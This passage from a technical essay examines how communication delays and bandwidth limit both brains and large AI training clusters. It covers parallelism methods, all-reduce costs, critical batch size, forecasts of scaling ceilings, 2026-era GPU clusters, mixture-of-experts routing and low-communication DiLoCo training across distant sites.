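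Wiring is also a problem at that scale. One design in Sandberg's 1999 paper, which he calls the cortex model, is a solid sphere thousands of kilometers wide. All its processors and memory are in an outer layer 1.35 kilometers thick, and optical links fill the interior, even though only 1 percent of the links are long-range.

Smaller components would shorten the delay in seconds but not necessarily in steps. If each unit completes a step in the time a signal takes to pass it, a signal takes about n^(1/3) steps to cross a machine of n units, however small the units are. That is about 1,000 steps for a billion units and about 4,400 for a brain's 86 billion neurons. The brain's actual S is much lower because neurons are slow even compared with axons. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd uses nearly the same ratio to measure how parallel a computer is, and finds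 that it stays above one even in extremely compressed matter. He recommends a large machine for highly parallel jobs and a compact one for jobs in which each step depends on the last.

### Whether brains are already near the limit

Several authors argue that evolution has left little room to improve the brain's wiring. Cochrane and colleagues thought the human brain was close to the limit for any system built from neurons. In 2002, Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues calculated that axons and dendrites should take up about 60 percent of gray matter in an optimal design, close to the share in real brains. Thinner wires would slow signals down, and thicker ones would push neurons farther apart. This is good evidence that local wiring suits its materials, but weak evidence about the best size for a whole brain.

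*Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, estimates that the brain's wiring uses no more than about ten times the minimum energy needed for reliable signals, and that the brain is probably only about ten times wider than its components strictly require. A much smaller brain with the same power would overheat. The essay also notes that the fastest nerve signals travel about 10 centimeters in the time of one pulse, while electrical signals in a computer travel up to about 10 centimeters in one clock cycle. It takes this as a sign that the sizes of brains and computers are both matched to their speeds.

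The match is less impressive than it seems, because it assumes the fastest axons and would be ten times worse at 10 meters per second. The energy argument is stronger, but it depends on the power supply. By the essay's estimate, an artificial brain that used 10 watts at 1 kHz would need 10 megawatts at 1 GHz. No animal could supply or survive that, but a large data center can provide it if the hardware is spread out enough to cool. The argument may explain why neurons are slow, but it doesn't show that other machines have to be.

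In *Energy and time determine scaling in biological and computer designs* (2016), Melanie Moses and colleagues compare the blood vessels of mammals with the wiring of microprocessors to find a principle that applies to both organisms and computers. Their model assumes that both networks minimize a combination of energy use and delivery time. It accounts for how metabolic rate changes with body size and how power use and performance change with chip size. They expect these relationships to change as computers rely more on many separate processors, much as metabolic scaling changed when multicellular animals evolved.

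This result supports the idea that similar trade-offs shape natural and artificial networks. But it does not apply directly to brain wiring, because blood vessels deliver supplies from one center, whereas axons link many places to many others. The model also does not set a maximum size for either kind of system.

### Repeaters, shared wires and stacked chips

Metal wires face a trade-off similar to that of axons. Markov explains that they can be fast or densely packed, but not both, because a thinner wire has more electrical resistance. By 2014, chips had up to 16 layers of wiring, with spacings that varied 32-fold. Thin, dense wires carried signals short distances and thick, fast ones carried them across the chip, much as a few wide axons carry the brain's most urgent signals.

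Long wires also need repeaters, small circuits that restore the signal. A wire's resistance and its capacitance (the charge needed to change its voltage) both grow with length, so without repeaters the delay grows as the square of the length. Dividing a wire into ten equal sections reduces the delay of each to a hundredth of the original and the total to a tenth, plus the time spent in the repeaters. The gaps in an axon's myelin restore the signal in much the same way.

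Repeaters make delay proportional to distance but cannot reduce it below the time light would take. They also use space and energy. Markov estimates that they made up 50 to 80 percent of all gates in high-performance chips. *Design Constraints for Nanometer Scale Quantum Computers* finds that a wire made entirely of active devices, each passing a bit to the next, would be slower than copper. An axon without myelin works similarly.

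Sharing wires saves more space. Each billion-bit wire in the earlier example could carry the pulses of 250,000 neurons, so about 10,000 of them could replace the 2.5 billion long-range axons of the human cortex. But the messages then have to share the wires' capacity. If units send messages to random places throughout a compact machine, traffic across its middle grows in proportion to the number of units, n, while the area available for wires grows only as n^(2/3). With a thousand times as many units, each would have a tenth as much long-distance capacity. The machine could spread out to make room for more wires, but its signals would then have farther to travel.

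Stacking chips brings units closer together. Four layers can hold the circuits of one chip in a quarter of the area, which halves the longest horizontal distances. Markov uses Fisher's bound to estimate the most stacking could achieve. A job that needs at least 10,000 steps on a flat machine would need at least 1,000 in three dimensions. But the number of layers must grow with the machine to achieve this gain, and two or three layers do not change how its delays scale.

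Heat makes a tall stack difficult. In the model in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, coolant pipes fill so much of a large sphere that the volume left for computing grows only as the square of the radius. The radius must then grow as the square root of the number of units, as on a flat chip, so a machine with a thousand times as many units would be about 32 times as wide instead of 10 times. Slowing the hardware to 3 percent of full speed would cut its heat a thousandfold, under Sandberg's assumptions. The share of a sphere one kilometer in radius that could hold processors would then rise from less than 1 percent to 86 percent, but each step would take about 30 times as long.

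## How communication limits the training of large AI models

Training a large AI model is one of the jobs that need constant exchanges across a whole hall of processors. The model behind a chatbot is an artificial neural network with up to trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training can take a million steps, each with three parts:

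- in the forward pass, the processors run a batch of tokens through the network's layers and compare its predictions with the actual text;
- in the backward pass, they work back through the layers to find the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the error;
- in the update, they change every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

In a dense model, where every token uses every parameter, the forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about four. A training step on a batch of b tokens therefore takes about 6·N·b operations for a model with N parameters. Each step needs the parameters updated by the previous step, so adding processors can shorten each step, but the steps must still run one after another.

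### Dividing a step among processors

Engineers can divide a step by data, by layer or within a layer, and they usually combine all three.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different share of the batch. Each copy computes a different gradient from its tokens, so the copies have to add their gradients together before updating the weights.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layer. The first chip holds the first few layers and passes their output to the second chip, and so on. The backward pass returns gradients along the same route. The chips send little data, but the last one is idle until the first results reach it. To keep all of them busy, engineers cut the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With P stages and m microbatches, each chip is idle for a fraction (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time. For 64 stages, that is 50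 percent with 64 microbatches and 9 percent with 640. A newer schedule fills the idle time by postponing part of the backward pass, and needs only about twice as many microbatches as stages.

Tensor parallelism divides each layer among several chips. A layer mostly multiplies its input by a large matrix of parameters. If each chip holds one block of the matrix, it can compute only part of each sum, so the chips have to add these parts together before the next layer can start.

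The table below shows how much data each method sends, using formulas from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). It assumes a dense model with 10^12 parameters in 100 blocks, each containing two matrices that are four times as long as they are wide. The batch has 16 million tokens, and there are 256 copies of the model, each running on 64 chips. Each value takes 2 bytes.

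| Method | What the chips send | How often | Sent per chip in each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, 256 copies | Gradients of the parameters | Once per step | 62 GB |
| Pipeline, 64 stages | Layer outputs and their gradients | For each microbatch, between stages | 9 GB |
| Tensor, 64 chips | Partial sums | Four times in every block | 750 GB |

The 750 gigabytes would take 15 seconds to cross a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second. Engineers therefore prefer to use tensor parallelism within small groups of chips connected by much faster links, and the other methods between groups.

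Sparse models offer a fourth method, expert parallelism. Each of their layers contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only one or a few. Different chips can hold different experts, and each token travels to the chips that hold its experts.

### The all-reduce

All-reduce is the step in which many processors combine their results and all receive the total. Suppose four processors form a ring and each divides its gradient into four parts. In three rounds, they pass parts around the ring, adding their own values each time, until every processor has the complete total for one part. In three more rounds, they pass these totals on. Each processor has then sent six quarters, or 1.5 times its own data. With n processors, each sends

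2(n − 1)/n

times its data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that this is the minimum if the processors do the adding themselves. It takes at least n − 1 messages before any processor can have a complete total, and another n − 1 to inform the rest. Network switches that add values as they pass through can roughly halve the traffic.

The factor is 1.5 for four processors and almost 2 for a thousand. Adding copies of the model therefore hardly changes how long the all-reduce takes, but it shortens the arithmetic, because each copy processes fewer tokens.

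In the example, each chip holds 1/64 of the parameters, so its gradient takes up 31 gigabytes. The chip has to send about twice that, which takes 1.25 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second. A step takes about 10^20 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 per second.

| Chips | Arithmetic (s) | All-reduce (s) | Whole step, at least (s) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 14.6 | 1.25 | 14.6 | 1 |
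| 163,840 | 1.46 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| 1,638,400 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 11 |

Chips can send data while they calculate, so a step can take less time than calculation and communication combined. But the all-reduce can't start until the backward pass begins to produce gradients, a third of the way through the arithmetic. With 16,384 chips, it fits easily into the remaining time. With ten times as many, it no longer fits, and with a hundred times as many, the chips are idle for almost nine-tenths of each step.

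Engineers could reduce the all-reduce time by spreading each copy over more chips, so that each chip has a smaller gradient to combine. However, this increases the communication within each copy and leaves less work for each chip. With 163,840 chips, each copy gets only 6,250 tokens. The newer schedule needs 127 microbatches for 64 stages, so each microbatch has only 49 tokens. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when the paper appeared, needs at least 300 tokens at a time. With fewer, it spends longer fetching parameters from its own memory than using them.

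### Why the batch cannot simply grow

If the batch grew in proportion to the number of chips, each chip would keep the same amount of work, and the all-reduce would always fit within the time spent computing. But beyond some size, a larger batch no longer speeds up learning.

The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the gradient for all the training text. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch allows the model to learn as much in about half the steps. Once the estimate is precise, more tokens hardly change it. The critical batch size marks the transition. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a 2018 formula by Sam McCandlish and colleagues for the progress made in one step:

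progress = maximum / (1 + c/b),

where b is the batch size and c the critical batch size. Doubling a batch of a tenth of the critical size increases the progress per step by 83 percent. At the critical size, doubling brings only 33 percent more, and at ten times the critical size only 5 percent.

The critical batch size seems to depend mainly on how much text the model trains on. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a measurement that puts it at 22.91·D^0.47 tokens, where D is the total number of training tokens. By a common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the example model needs 20 trillion tokens, which would make its critical batch size about 41 million tokens. The example's batch of 16 million could therefore grow to about two and a half times its size. On 163,840 chips, the arithmetic would then take 3.7 seconds per step, leaving plenty of time for the all-reduce.

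This headroom grows more slowly than the training runs do. If the training text doubles, the critical batch size rises by only 39 percent, so the number of steps has to rise by 44 percent. The figure of 41 million is also a long extrapolation from a measurement on a model with 302 million parameters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same formula for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the length in the example. It keeps its batches at least 20 percent below the critical size to be safe.

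The critical batch size also changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off, with a similar pattern in models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Starting with a small batch and enlarging it during training gave the smaller model a slightly better result in 43 percent fewer steps. This method uses the available parallelism at the right time but does not remove the limit. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also warns that the largest batch a cluster can handle may not be the best one.

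### Forecasts of a slowdown and a ceiling

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run could become before communication seriously slowed it down. They assumed that the run must finish within three months and that larger models train on proportionally more text. Their program searched for the fastest way to combine the forms of parallelism on clusters of H100s, arranged in groups of eight with fast links inside each group and slower links between groups. They ignored equipment failures and assumed that the work divides evenly, so their results are optimistic in those respects.

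The paper measures the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the computation uses, fell below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10^28 for sparse ones. The largest run in 2024 was about a hundredth of this size, and at the growth rate of the time, runs would reach the limit in about three years. Finishing 2 × 10^28 operations in three months would take about 6.4 million chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

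Extra chips are still useful past this point. While bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, is the limit, utilization falls roughly as the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Eight times as many chips would then do four to five times as much work, so returns diminish, but total work does not peak at any number of chips.

Latency sets a much harder limit. The calculation assumes a network of 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens:

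- each block needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two stages of work in the backward pass, one after the other, which makes 400 in all;
- each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time to start the calculation and exchange the results, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds;
- three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps, or 9 × 10^15 tokens;
- at 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough to train a model with about 4 × 10^14 parameters, which takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

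For a given design and deadline, adding chips cannot make a training run larger than a certain size, because each stage has to wait for the previous one. That maximum would rise if the network had fewer layers or the run lasted longer.

Faster hardware would raise both limits, but improving only one kind of hardware helps much less than improving two together. The simulation gave these thresholds for dense models:

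| Change to an H100 cluster | Utilization falls at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 |
| One-tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 |
| Fast links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both | 5 × 10^31 |

The batch size matters even more, because in their formulas the largest possible run grows as the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. They assumed that the critical batch size grows as the 1/6 power of training compute. If it grew with an exponent of 0.33, as in a rule from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, utilization would stay high until 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The measurement cited in *Power Lines* implies an exponent between the two, about 0.24, if training text and parameters grow in proportion.

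This makes the position of the limits very uncertain, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out. A plausible change in one exponent moves the first threshold by five orders of magnitude. The reason for expecting limits at all is much more solid, since it requires only that some steps depend on earlier ones and that messages take time. Money could run out before training reaches these limits. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars.

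### Losses in clusters of up to 2,048 chips

Communication already causes losses in clusters far smaller than those the forecast considers. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) describes training language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on up to 2,048 H100s. The training used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and collects the rest from other chips as needed. This saves memory, but collecting the slices takes longer as more chips join.

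In one experiment training a model with 7 billion parameters, each chip processed two examples per batch, so the batch grew with the number of chips. With up to 128 chips, the chips could do most of their communication while computing. From 128 to 2,048 chips, the speed per chip fell by 37 percent, so 16 times as many chips processed only ten times as many tokens per second. Power use per chip fell by 6 percent, from 658 to 620 watts, because a waiting chip uses almost as much electricity as a busy one. Each token therefore took about 50 percent more energy.

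The gain in useful training may be smaller still. With 2,048 chips, the batch contained about 17 million tokens. For a model of this size trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the formula in *Power Lines* gives a critical batch size of only about 4 million tokens.

A second experiment kept the batch at 32 examples as the number of chips grew. Utilization fell from 40 percent on 16 chips to less than 15 percent on 256, so the larger cluster was at most six times as fast with 16 times as many chips. This test is harsher than a large training run, because 32 examples contain only about 130,000 tokens and large runs use batches of millions. But Fernandez and colleagues also report that utilization fell by more than 30 percent between 512 and 2,048 chips in tests at the scale of a full training run.

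Some of the losses came from the choice of method, since adding tensor parallelism to the sharded method increased speed by 53 percent on 2,048 chips. The results therefore show that a method that works well on 100 chips can work badly on 2,000, but not how well the best method would work on 100,000.

Faster chips can make the communication bottleneck worse. The H100 has more than three times the arithmetic speed of its predecessor, the A100, but only 50 percent more bandwidth to its memory and to nearby chips. In the same training task, utilization fell from 60 percent on the A100 to 41 percent on the H100, although the H100 was still about twice as fast.

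### Clusters and networks in late 2026

Single training jobs now use tens of thousands of chips working in sync. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies, describes jobs on 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI training. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs and that 400,000 more are coming. The 100,000 figure may cover several stages of training rather than one synchronized job.

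Company totals are larger, but a company's GPUs also run finished models and many separate jobs. SpaceXAI is approaching 1.44 million GPUs, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings. Meta plans to expand it to about a million GPUs and operate them in lockstep, according to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026).

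Bandwidth has improved since the 2024 forecast. Prometheus connects GPUs in groups of 72 instead of eight, and each GPU has a network connection of 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second. That is twice the speed in the worked example, so the all-reduce would take about 0.6 seconds instead of 1.25. Araujo and colleagues measured 92 gigabytes per second per connection when 42,000 GPUs exchanged data with their neighbors at the same time, so such clusters can come close to the nominal speed, at least for this simple traffic pattern.

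Latency has not improved in the same way. Even a two-byte message took 5.1 microseconds between GPUs attached to the same switches and 6.5 microseconds between more distant ones, similar to the times in the forecast. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through optical fiber, so within a building, most of the delay comes from the equipment at either end rather than from distance.

The network's layout keeps this delay from growing much with the size of the cluster. Araujo and colleagues split each 800-gigabit connection into eight slower ones that run through separate sets of switches. Each switch then has 512 ports instead of 64, so two layers can connect 131,072 GPUs. The longest route passes through three switches, compared with five or seven in a conventional network. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) report in *OCP Summit 2026* that Meta now has a switch with twice the capacity.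 If engineers split its connections in the same way, two layers could connect about 524,000 GPUs, because the number of GPUs grows as the square of the number of ports.

The forecast also left out rare faults, which affect larger clusters more. In a synchronized job, every GPU must wait for the slowest transfer. When a faulty optical component interrupted the links of three machines in the 50,000-GPU job, the whole job slowed by about 25 percent for a minute. Lee and colleagues report that Prometheus now averages more than 54,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour, and one on a million GPUs about every three minutes.

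Meta nevertheless achieved more than 85 percent goodput in the main phase of training its Muse Wonder models. Goodput is the share of a cluster's time spent on productive training, so it mainly reflects interruptions. It differs from utilization because a GPU that runs without interruption at 40 percent of its peak speed can have 100 percent goodput. The figure shows that failures are manageable at this scale, but it doesn't measure how much time the GPUs spend waiting for data.

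None of these clusters is large enough to test the forecast. If each GPU performed 10^15 useful operations per second, 100,000 of them would complete about 8 × 10^26 in three months, a twenty-fifth of the training size at which utilization was forecast to fall. A million would complete about 8 × 10^27. The larger groups of linked GPUs should also have raised that threshold, though by less than the twentyfold gain in the simulation, where fast links joined every chip.

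A shortage of power and cooling is already splitting up clusters below that size. Clusters with more than 100,000 chips are starting to outgrow single data centers, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). A signal takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. That delay hardly matters for an all-reduce once per step, but tensor parallelism would need 400 exchanges in series, adding at least two seconds.

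It therefore makes sense to keep each copy of the model at one site and send only gradients between sites. For the model with 10^12 parameters, each site would have to send 2 terabytes to the other at every step. Sending that much in 1.25 seconds would require a connection of about 13 terabits per second in each direction, unless the sites compressed their gradients or combined them less often.

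## How training systems reduce communication, and how far the comparison with brains holds

A connection of 13 terabits per second between two training sites would be very expensive, so engineers look for ways to send less data between distant chips.

### Keeping heavy traffic local

The simplest way to reduce communication time is to keep heavy traffic within a group of closely linked chips, as with tensor parallelism. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports the effect for DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model whose experts occupied 64 chips. When all 64 belonged to one linked group of 72, sending tokens to the experts and back took about 20 percent of training time before any optimization. When the traffic had to cross slower links between machines, it took 40 to 60 percent. Relative to the other work, communication therefore took about three to six times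 as long over the slower links. The slower setup also used older chips. Faster chips tend to spend a larger share of their time communicating, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of close links.

If a job does not fit into one group, engineers can reduce the traffic on the slow links. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a scheme in which each machine collects the tokens from all the others, discards those not routed to its experts and distributes the rest over its internal links. With experts spread over 16 devices, training was about 15 percent faster than when every device exchanged tokens directly with every other.

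Training systems can also reduce communication by putting experts that tokens often use together on the same chip, as *Mozart* (2026) does. A token that needs eight experts on eight different chips must be sent as eight copies, but four are enough if the experts share chips in pairs. The saving depends on how regularly tokens use the same combinations of experts.

### Using only part of the model for each token

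Engineers also call sparse models mixture-of-experts models. In each expert layer, a small network called the router chooses which experts process each token. The experts' results then return to the token's original chip, which adds them together, weighted by the router's scores (*Fine-grained Computation-Communication Overlap via Tile-level Signaling and Scheduling for Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026).

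In *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, Wojdyla (2026) describes training a model with 535 billion parameters. Each token used about 23 billion of them, or 4 percent. Training required 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so holding the model took at least 44 chips. Spreading the experts across linked chips made it practical to train a model about 50 percent larger with the same arithmetic per token.

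However, the chips reached only 21.5 percent of their peak arithmetic speed. Tokens also do not divide evenly among experts, and each expert had a fixed capacity, so the system dropped 3.4 percent of token-to-expert assignments. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reduces this imbalance by adding a training penalty for using experts unevenly.

Routing data to experts adds communication. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 expert layers with two exchanges each, so a forward pass needs 116 exchanges, one after another. Small experts finish quickly, which leaves little arithmetic to do while the data travels. A mixture-of-experts model therefore saves arithmetic but can spend a larger share of its time on communication. Even so, *MegaScale-MoE* found that distributing whole experts among chips consistently outperformed dividing each expert among several chips.

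### Letting distant sites work apart

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed that distant sites exchange results only once every few hundred steps. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. One cycle works as follows:

- every site starts with the same copy of the model;
- each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others;
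- each site calculates how far its parameters have moved, and the sites average these changes;
- an additional update rule applies the average to the shared model, taking into account the direction of earlier cycles;
- every site receives the updated model and starts again.

The test trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight workers that exchanged results every 500 steps. This method sent 500 times less data than standard data parallelism for the same amount of text and arithmetic. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was slightly better, at 15.02 compared with 15.30. Exchanging results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 percent.

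Increasing the number of workers from eight to 64 improved this small model only slightly. Perplexity fell from 15.02 to 14.96, although the model trained on eight times as much text. A single worker that made eight times as many updates in sequence did better, reaching 14.72.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested how the loss in quality changes with model size. They used cycles of 30 steps and kept the total text the same regardless of the number of copies. The table shows the change in prediction error compared with standard training.

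| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Adding copies increases the error, but by less in larger models. By their formula for standard training, a model about 3 percent smaller would also have an error 0.3 percent higher, so the loss is modest. The improvement with two copies must come from the additional update rule, not from working apart, because a single copy, which has no other copy to communicate with, improves by at least as much.

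The method also works with larger batches, which eases the limit set by the critical batch size. According to the formulas Charles and colleagues fitted, using two copies of a model with 10 billion parameters makes the best batch size about three times as large as in standard training, and using four makes it almost five times as large.

### Sending less at a time and not waiting

The original method still sends the whole model at once, and every site waits for it to arrive. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) had the sites exchange a few layers at a time, continue training while the data travelled, and send each value in only four bits.

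With two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, this method matched the error of standard training on 250 billion tokens while sending 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the calculated training time was 8.75 hours, compared with 1,097 hours for standard training. With unlimited bandwidth, either method would take 6.75 hours.

A similar 400-fold reduction would cut the 13 terabits per second in the earlier example to about 32 gigabits per second. But that example has a trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the largest models in these quality tests. Compression also has a limit. In a later test on a 2-billion-parameter model, four bits per value hardly changed the error, but two bits raised it by 32 percent.

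*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train several copies of a model without requiring them to keep pace with one another. Each copy trains independently and, at each step, exchanges one of the model's 24 fragments with a central synchronizer, which can proceed without copies that are slow or have failed. In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, training with eight copies was productive 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for standard training that can drop and restore groups of chips.

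Model quality was close to that of standard training. For a model with 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens without failures, average scores were 69.8 and 70.1 on text tests and 58.8 and 58.7 on image tests. Individual results varied more. After further training, the new method's model scored 18.6 on a knowledge test, compared with 21.4 for standard training, but 35.4 on a mathematics test, compared with 23.8. With simulated failures, the mathematics score was 28.7, so much of this variation may be noise.

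According to Douillard, Rush and colleagues, the DiLoCo variant in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) produced a worse model than standard training, and further training did not close the gap. The good results from other versions may therefore depend on careful tuning.

### Training between real sites

Two published runs show that the approach works over real long-distance connections. Developers trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers around the world with a method based on DiLoCo (Senghaas, 2025). In 2026, Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Douillard, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, 2026).

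The Google run, with eight copies, was about as fast as the same method with all copies in one place, and more than 20 times as fast as standard training over the same links. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison with standard training somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. The result is good evidence that sites can train together over ordinary connections, but it does not show how much a well-connected pair of sites would gain.

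Both models are small compared with the trillion-parameter example, and neither run shows how large a model companies can train across sites by other means. Faster links would instead allow more frequent exchanges, and Shilov reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that connect data centers in different regions.

### Likenesses between clusters and brains

Brains and clusters have some features in common, but a similar layout can have different causes.

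| Likeness | Shared mechanism or resemblance | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local modules | Shared: long connections use more of a limited resource | Bassett and colleagues compared wiring in a chip and in brains |
| Sparse long links | Partly shared: both save capacity, but in different ways | Separate measurements of axons and networks |
| A few fast channels | Resemblance in clusters, closer to a shared mechanism on chips | Separate measurements of axons and wires |
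| Specialization | Resemblance | Ringo's simulation, which tested delay but not experts |

Brains and training clusters both keep most communication local because long connections use up resources, mainly space in a brain and equipment and waiting time in a cluster. Bassett and colleagues came closest to testing this similarity, but they studied the wiring of a small circuit rather than a cluster's network. *Mozart* applies the same principle by placing experts so that less data has to travel.

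DiLoCo and the brain both limit long-distance communication, but in different ways. Every chip in a cluster can reach every other through switches, and DiLoCo saves bandwidth by exchanging the whole model less often. In the brain, most cortical neurons have no axon that reaches a distant area, and a larger brain connects an even smaller share of its neurons directly.

The comparison between fast links and thick axons is weaker, because a cluster's fastest links join chips that are close together, while a brain's widest axons help signals cross long distances. The thick long-distance wires on a single chip are a better match, since thickness lowers resistance in both wires and axons.

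Specialized experts reduce arithmetic but add communication, because each token has to be sent to whichever experts the router selects. Specialized cortical areas look similar, but they have almost the opposite effect on communication. Kaas argues that specialized modules shorten a brain's connections.

DiLoCo provides little evidence about Ringo's conjecture that slow connections make the hemispheres specialize, even though its copies work apart for long periods. In the 2023 experiments, Douillard, Feng and colleagues gave each of eight workers a different kind of text. The final perplexity was almost the same as when every worker had a random mixture, 15.02 compared with 15.08. But each cycle ends by making all the copies identical, which erases any specialization, and the hemispheres never do this.

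### Where the comparison breaks down

Clusters can reuse a wire for different messages, such as gradients at one moment and tokens at the next, but a brain cannot reuse an axon this way. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) explains that any chip may send tokens to any other, in amounts that depend on the router's choices. Learning can change the strength of an axon's synapses, but the axon would have to grow to reach a distant new target.

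A cluster can also stop or slow down without losing what the model has learned. In the decoupled method, a failed copy can get recent parameters from a healthy one and rejoin the run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also combined two generations of chips. The slowest copies were 18 percent slower than the fastest, but the resulting model matched the quality of one trained with all copies waiting for each other. Brains tolerate some damage too. Cats, for example, survive after surgeons cut the corpus callosum. But an animal cannot suspend its brain for repairs, and reacting at half speed could be fatal.

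A brain learns and acts through the same axons, so a slow connection can affect both. A company can instead train a model on one set of machines and use it on another. Douillard, Feng and colleagues point out that a model trained with DiLoCo has the same size and speed in use as one trained in the standard way, so the long delays between training sites do not slow it once training ends. Using a large model still requires communication, because its experts may occupy many chips, but those chips do not have to be at the distant sites that trained it.

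### More copies or a larger network

The most important difference is that a brain with ten times as many neurons is one larger network, and the added neurons have to connect to the rest. In the earlier training example, a cluster with ten times as many chips holds ten times as many copies of the same model.

The closest biological equivalent of data parallelism would be a group of animals with identical brains that learn separately and then average the strengths of their synapses, which no animal can do. The small gain from using 64 workers instead of eight, and the time a growing cluster loses to the all-reduce, are therefore evidence of diminishing returns to adding copies of a network, not to enlarging the network.

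A larger model is a better counterpart to a larger brain. The relevant communication is then the traffic within each copy of the model, such as partial sums and tokens sent to experts. This traffic can make a larger model slower to train and use, but message delays don't change its predictions if the chips perform the same calculations.

Artificial networks therefore let researchers measure returns to size separately from delay, which is hard to do in animals. In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, the prediction error of models trained the standard way fell from 3.167 with 90 million parameters to 2.090 with 10 billion. Each doubling lowered the error by about 6 percent, so equal additions of parameters brought smaller and smaller improvements, but performance did not peak in this range. The larger models also trained on proportionally more text, and prediction error is only a rough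 guide to ability. Still, these diminishing returns cannot come from conduction delay, because the time a message takes does not affect the result of the calculation.
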